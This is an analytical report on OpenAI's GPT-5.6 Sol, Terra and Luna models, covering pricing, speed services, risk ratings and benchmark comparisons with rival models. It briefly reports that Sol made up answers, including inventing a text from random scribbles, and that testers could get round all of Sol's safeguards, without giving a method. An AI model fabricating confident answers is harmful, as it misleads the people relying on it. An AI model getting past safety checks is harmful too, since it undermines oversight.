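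Cost per task is also more useful than price per token for comparisons with Anthropic's models, because each company divides text into tokens differently. OpenAI estimated that Sol cost about half as much as Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index and about a third less on the Coding Agent Index. Terra scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on the coding index, and Luna beat Opus 4.8, each at about a quarter of the cost. According to ndurner, Artificial Analysis found that running the whole Intelligence Index cost a third as much with Sol as with Fable 5, or half as much per task. These figures support OpenAI's claim that Sol was considerably cheaper than Fable 5, at least on these tests.

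### How OpenAI estimated cost and waiting time

OpenAI simulated the costs and waiting times in its charts from production data, accounting for input tokens, output tokens and tool use. Simulation removes the effect of a busy server on a particular day, but outsiders can't repeat it without OpenAI's production data.

According to the charts' footnotes, OpenAI simulated waiting times at "fast API speeds" but costs at "regular API pricing". A customer who paid the regular price would probably wait longer than the charts suggest, and one who wanted the faster service would pay more. After 30 July, OpenAI offered Fast mode for Sol, which was up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service at twice the price. The charts are therefore more reliable for comparing models on cost or time separately than for showing what speed a Sol customer would get at a given price.

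For the cybersecurity test ExploitGym, OpenAI adjusted the times from its faster internal service to match the public one. Some adjusted times exceeded the test's limits of two and six hours, although the actual runs had stayed within them. A customer on the public service could therefore have needed more than two hours to get a "two-hour" result. For ExploitBench, another cybersecurity test, OpenAI published no chart of waiting times because it considered its estimates unreliable.

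### The promised Cerebras service

In June, OpenAI promised to offer Sol in July at up to 750 tokens per second on unusually large AI chips made by Cerebras. It launched the service on 13 August, and only as a preview for selected customers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes it as up to 14 times faster than the standard service, which would put standard speed at about 54 tokens per second. At those rates, writing 20,000 tokens takes about 27 seconds instead of more than six minutes. The faster service doesn't reduce the time an agent spends waiting for other software.

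OpenAI gave no price for the service in the announcement. The trading firm Jane Street was an early customer. OpenAI's engineers used the service to investigate system failures, where a few minutes can matter a lot.

Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) promised no loss of quality. Two weeks later, Cerebras emphasised that the service ran the full Sol model, not a smaller one, which companies sometimes substitute to gain speed. Cerebras still described the service as a preview. OpenAI had delivered the speed it promised, but late and to few people.

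Ultrafast also complicates the choice between the three models. OpenAI had presented Luna as the fast option, and most customers who needed very quick answers had to accept a less capable model, but those with access to Ultrafast no longer had to.

### The risk rating of the smaller models

OpenAI rated Terra and Luna High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, the same as Sol. Tencent Technology reported that OpenAI had never before given its small, fast models that rating at the launch of a new series. On OpenAI's capture-the-flag puzzles, Terra scored 91.8% and Luna 85.2%, both above OpenAI's threshold for High.

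The models can share a High rating without being equally dangerous, because High covers a wide range of ability. Luna scored far below Sol at building attacks on ExploitBench, and slightly below GPT-5.5 on the puzzles. OpenAI said it adjusted the safeguards to each model's capabilities. Still, the rating matters more for a cheap model in one respect, because someone with a small budget can make many more attempts with it.

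### The price cuts

On 30 July, three weeks after the general release, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. Sol's price stayed the same until 21 August, when OpenAI introduced a promotional rate lasting until at least 21 November, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job | Example job at launch |
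|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | $1.20 | $1.60 |
| Terra | $2.00 | $12.00 | $0.64 | $0.80 |
| Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.064 | $0.32 |

OpenAI said it was passing on efficiency savings, some of which Sol had helped find. Under human direction, Sol had rewritten the programs that carry out the model's calculations, which helped cut the cost of running it by 20%. It had also run hundreds of experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two savings are separate, together they lower the cost by about 30%, which could cover Terra's price cut but not Luna's.

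Competition probably explains part of the price cuts. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) reported that customers had become much more interested in price and cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic. Willison thought Luna's new price "completely changes the landscape" for cheap models.

The price cut also changed how well the models' results fitted their prices. After it, Luna cost almost exactly the same as GPT-5.4 nano, so the comparison in OpenAI's documentation now held for price as well. OpenAI claimed that Luna beat Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam at a cost nearly 99% lower. The 80% price cut alone accounts for that figure, because it reduced Luna's cost from one-sixteenth of Fable 5's to 1.25%.

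Terra became harder to justify. At launch it had cost two and a half times as much per token as Luna, but now it cost ten times as much, for similar results on professional work. With Sol's promotion, Terra also cost slightly more than half as much as Sol for the example job. Terra still made sense for long documents and for technical work that was too difficult for Luna but didn't need Sol.

### What became of the tiers

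On 6 August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT. Luna became the default for everyday conversations on the free and cheapest plans, while Plus and Pro subscribers got the updated Sol with a slider for reasoning effort. The two models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's previous fast model. In its system card, *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), OpenAI again rated both models High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

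Luna clearly improved on GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. It made over 60% fewer factual errors on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, and about 30% fewer on two other sets of questions. On HealthBench Professional, the August version of Luna scored 44.1, against 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The July version had scored 55.7, probably because OpenAI ran the August version at low reasoning effort, as most ChatGPT users would.

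Coding products kept the July versions, so for a time there were two models named GPT-5.6 Sol and two named GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI had introduced the naming system to make choices clearer, but it had to add the month in its own system card to tell the versions apart.

The tiers later advanced separately, as OpenAI had said they would. OpenAI's later price list includes GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. It also adds a fourth tier, Astra, above Sol, so Sol is no longer the best model OpenAI sells. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol.

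## Was GPT-5.6 Sol OpenAI's strongest model, and how did it compare with rivals?

Sol was probably OpenAI's strongest general-purpose model when the company released it in July, but it wasn't clearly stronger than every rival. It beat GPT-5.5 on almost every test OpenAI published. OpenAI's phrase "a step function better" fits some of those results, but the improvement on the broadest independent measure was ordinary. Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed slightly ahead in the main overall rankings, and by the autumn several newer models had passed both.

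### Better than GPT-5.5

Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on all but one of the nearly 40 tests in OpenAI's July table. The exception was the longest version of MRCR v2, the test of finding text in long conversations, where GPT-5.5 scored 74% and Sol scored 73.8%. OpenAI chose the tests and some overlap, but Sol's lead on almost all of them leaves little doubt that it was the better model. Artificial Analysis also put Sol about four points ahead on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests.

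GPT-5.5 Pro is a tougher comparison, and OpenAI left it out of the table. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, includes both Sol and GPT-5.5 Pro. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) recorded Sol in first place on 11 July with 161.61, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.01. Epoch AI's data from 1 September had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, with 161.71 to Sol's 161.06. Each score has a 90% interval almost six points wide, so the two models were about equal on this measure. OpenAI also released a Pro version of Sol in July, the natural match for GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch's data has no score for it.

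### Three tests at different levels of difficulty

How large the improvement looks depends on the test and on how one measures it:

| Test | Sol | GPT-5.5 | Gain in points | Share of the remaining gap to 100% that Sol closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (abstract reasoning) | 7.78% | 0.43% | 7.35 | 7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83% | 72.5% | 10.5 | 38% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 93.6% | 1.0 | 16% |

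GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so Sol's lead is about two questions. GPT-5.5 had already scored 93.6%, which left at most 6.4 points to gain, and perhaps fewer if some questions have wrong or disputed answers. The test therefore couldn't show a large improvement even if there was one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also outscored Fable 5 on it, 94.3% to 92.6%, although Fable 5 was far ahead on the Intelligence Index.

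On FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol's score corresponds to 34 of 41 problems, about four more than GPT-5.5 solved. That lead of about 10 percentage points is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, which is about nine points. Sol also led GPT-5.5 on the easier tiers, 89% to 85.3%.

Better evidence of Sol's mathematical ability came the day after its public release. Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes OpenAI's Ethan Knight, who announced that Sol in ultra mode had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, one can choose a set of loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. Mathematicians had tried to prove this for about 50 years. Sol used 64 subagents, took just under an hour, and wrote a version of the proof that a computer can check. The result is remarkable, but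 measuring Sol's improvement on GPT-5.5 would require giving GPT-5.5 the same prompt and 64 subagents.

### How much of the ARC-AGI-3 score came from the harness

Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 18 times GPT-5.5's, but GPT-5.5 had scored close to zero, so even a small gain would produce a very large ratio. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called Sol's result incredible both for being good and for being bad in *OpenAI GPT-5.6: AI Could Do Anything, Then It Met ARC-AGI-3*.

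The benchmark consists of two-dimensional puzzle games with no instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so Sol's 7.78% isn't a percentage of games solved.

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled by the low score and looked at how Sol had played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

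OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Sol was therefore much better at these games than its official score suggests. But the size of its improvement over GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3 is unknown, because OpenAI gave no score for GPT-5.5 with the same settings, and the official harness may have lowered that model's score just as much.

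### Was it a "step function"?

A step function should mean more than a better score, since nearly every new flagship gets one. One reasonable test is whether the model improved by more than earlier releases had led people to expect. Epoch's index allows a rough check:

| Model | Release date | Index score | Gain on the previous model | Weeks since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.63 | | |
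| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.31 | 3.7 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.49 | 3.2 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.67 | 2.2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.06 | 2.4 | 11 |

The table leaves out the Pro versions and GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. Sol's gain was smaller than two of the three before it. Epoch found that the best score on the index had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, one would expect a gain of

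14 × 77/365 ≈ 3.0 points

in the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and Sol. Sol gained 2.4, which is about what the trend predicts given the uncertainty in the scores. By this standard it was a normal release in a period of fast progress.

Sol's gains were very uneven, though, and an average over many benchmarks can hide a jump in one area. Sol improved by 15 points on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer, and by 26 on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. On GraphWalks with a million tokens of input, its score rose from 45.4% to 77.1%. People who needed those abilities could reasonably call Sol a step change, but someone who mainly asked it science questions might not have noticed much difference.

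Early users disagreed in much the same way. One user told Mowshowitz that Sol was a "massive step up" at reviewing code, while another found it a little smarter in conversation but "not a visible step change". Mowshowitz collected these comments from people who chose to reply to him, so they show the range of opinion better than how common each view was. He also says Sol ran one level of reasoning effort above its setting for the first few days, so some early impressions may have been too favourable.

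OpenAI's next generation made a much clearer step forward on ARC-AGI-3 than Sol did. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning. At its highest effort in the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a "noticeable step-function change".

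### Sol against Anthropic's and Google's models

OpenAI's July table has Sol ahead of Anthropic's models on some broad tests and behind on others:

| Test | Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 58.9 | 59.9 | 55.7 |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks, Elo) | 1,747.8 | 1,759.6 | 1,600.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 52.7% | 40.5% | 45.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 62.6% | none | 54.8% |
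| Toolathlon (work with many software tools) | 58% | 61.7% | 59.9% |

Sol and Fable 5 are nearly tied in the first two rows. Fable 5's lead on GDPval-AA means its work would beat Sol's about 52% of the time. Sol was well ahead of Google's two models on both measures. The better of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 50.2 on the Intelligence Index and 1,348.8 on GDPval-AA.

Fable 5's one-point lead on the Intelligence Index came mainly from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Fable 5 scored 40 and Sol 22, on a scale that goes up to 100. Artificial Analysis found that Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 on this test but made up an answer more often when it lacked the right one. Sol showed a similar weakness on other tests. It ranked 59th of 158 on a benchmark of whether models detect nonsense questions, according to The Aggregate Digest. Riley Goodside,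 known for his experiments with prompts, gave both models random scribbles and asked them to read the "handwriting". Sol invented a text, while Fable 5 replied that it couldn't read the scribbles.

On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects, Sol's documents and slides looked better than any other model's. But Sol met 42% of the experts' requirements, while Fable 5 met 56%. The gap in their ratings for analysis implies that Fable 5's analysis would win about 73% of comparisons with Sol's.

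Sol's clearest loss in the table was on Toolathlon, where it trailed Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and both versions of Mythos. OpenAI claimed a record on OSWorld 2.0, but it named only Opus 4.8 as a rival and listed no score for Fable 5 or either Mythos model.

### Agents' Last Exam and its two scores

OpenAI featured Agents' Last Exam most prominently in its July announcement. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from projects that professionals had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. One task is to calculate legal fees from a billing register under a jurisdiction's rules. The agent works on a virtual machine with the software an expert would use, and a program compares its output with a hidden reference. The program gives partial credit, so a model can score 50% without finishing half of the tasks.

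OpenAI's text gives Sol 53.6 on this test, but its table gives 52.7%. Berkeley RDI, which runs the benchmark, identifies the first figure in *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) as Sol's average score on the public leaderboard in the Codex harness at xhigh, the second-highest reasoning effort. OpenAI doesn't explain the 52.7%, which may come from a run at a different effort level, such as max. The difference is too small to affect the ranking.

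OpenAI emphasised that Sol had beaten Fable 5 by 13.1 points, but Fable 5 was not Anthropic's best model on this test. The older Opus 4.8 scored higher, so Sol's lead over the nearest Claude model was 8.4 points using the score in the text, or 7.5 using the table. Fable 5's safeguards sometimes redirect a task to Opus 4.8, but that alone shouldn't bring its score below Opus 4.8's. Fable 5's low score may therefore reflect its settings or harness more than its general ability.

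Sol's lead was even smaller for fully completed tasks. It finished 30.6% and Opus 4.8 finished 27%, according to The Aggregate Digest. With 152 tasks, that is a difference of five or six, less than the standard error. Sol was probably the best model on Agents' Last Exam in July, but OpenAI's comparison with Fable 5 made Sol's lead look much safer than it was.

### More work for each token and dollar

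In July, OpenAI mainly emphasized Sol's efficiency rather than the highest score. A company with a fixed budget may prefer a slightly weaker but much cheaper model so it can run more jobs or check each one twice. OpenAI reported that Sol at medium effort still beat Fable 5 by 11.4 points on Agents' Last Exam, at about a quarter of the estimated cost. On OSWorld 2.0, Sol beat Opus 4.8 with 85% fewer output tokens.

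Independent figures support the comparison with Anthropic. Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $1.04 per Intelligence Index task for Sol, and Mowshowitz gives $2.75 for Fable 5. Sol scores one point lower on the index, a small loss given that it costs over 60% less per task.

The saving in output tokens over GPT-5.5 was much smaller. At max effort, Sol averaged 15,000 output tokens per task on the index, against 16,000 for GPT-5.5, but got better results.

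### Mowshowitz's view before and after using Sol

Mowshowitz judged in June, from the system card alone, that Sol was better than GPT-5.5 but not as good as Mythos. He did not think Sol's Terminal-Bench record was typical of its wider abilities. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* rated Sol higher, describing it as comparable to Mythos.

After the public release, Mowshowitz compared Sol with Fable 5, the Anthropic model that most people could use. He thought more highly of Sol than before but still considered Fable 5 "the best" model. He found Fable 5 substantially better on the problems that demand the most intelligence, and more trustworthy as an agent. He preferred Sol for much practical work, including web searches and operating a computer. He recommended using both, with Fable 5 as the planner and Sol as the "workhorse".

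He acknowledged that the two models looked comparable on OpenAI's benchmark results alone, which would favour Sol because it was cheaper and faster. He ranked Fable 5 higher partly because of his own use and other people's reports, which are hard to check. He also noted that the government had let OpenAI release Sol even though testers could get round all its safeguards, while Fable 5 had been taken offline over a narrower weakness. That is weak evidence about ability, since politics and confusion about the rules could also explain the different treatment.

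Testers at the media company Every divided work between the models similarly. Sol was their favourite model to collaborate with, but they still gave Fable 5 the assignments they wanted to hand off completely (Parrott, 2026, *Vibe Check*). They had used Sol for about a month before the government review, longer than most early reviewers.

### What users preferred

Preference rankings score models by people's choices instead of fixed answers. This makes them useful for judging qualities like clarity and design, but they also reward wrong answers that look good. On Design Arena in July, Sol ranked second of 151 models for website design and second of 132 for data visualisation. On Agent Arena, it placed between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

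Sol did less well in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's models led Text Arena in July, and ApX, a site that collects benchmark results, later listed Sol 23rd with a rating of 1,485. The low rank exaggerates the gap, because many models have similar ratings. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was sixth in July with 1,490, and a model rated five points higher than another wins about 51% of comparisons between them.

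### When newer models overtook Sol

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 15 days after Sol became public. On Epoch's index, Opus 5 scored 161.59, half a point above Sol. Its lead was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 30.2% and Sol's official score was 7.8%.

OpenAI published its 38.3% for Sol five days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's co-founder, François Chollet, accepted OpenAI's settings as fair because they were available to every customer and not designed for the benchmark. But the 38.3% came from the public games, where Sol had already scored 13.3% in the official harness. Sol's 7.8% came from a separate set that ARC Prize keeps partly private, and Opus 5's record appears to come from that set too. If the new settings had raised Sol's score there by the same proportion, it would have reached about 22%,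 still below Opus 5. OpenAI showed that the official harness had lowered Sol's score, but not that Sol was better than Opus 5.

OpenAI later released GPT-6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-5.6 Sol as deprecated and suggests the newer model instead. In October, GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model, passed GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* lists Terra at 60.0 with max effort and 55.9 with low effort, both higher than either of GPT-5.6 Sol's July scores.

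Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows how the models compared in November on a revised set of 122 tasks:

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 10.2 million |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% | 8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 21.5 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% | 5.1 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41.8% | 69.8% | 5.5 million |
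| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% | 3.1 million |

Sol ranked 11th of 15 entries. The leaders are within a few tasks of one another and used different harnesses, so their exact order means little, but Gemini 4 Carbon completed 56 tasks to Sol's 37. Google had gone from well behind Sol to well ahead of it in four months. Sol used the fewest tokens of any model in the table, although GPT-6 Astra used only two million more tokens and completed 15 more tasks.

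It's unclear whether Sol's 62.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is still the highest score. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 as the leader with 44.33%, but that figure counts only workflows an agent completed in full, and OpenAI didn't say in its table whether Sol's score included partial credit.
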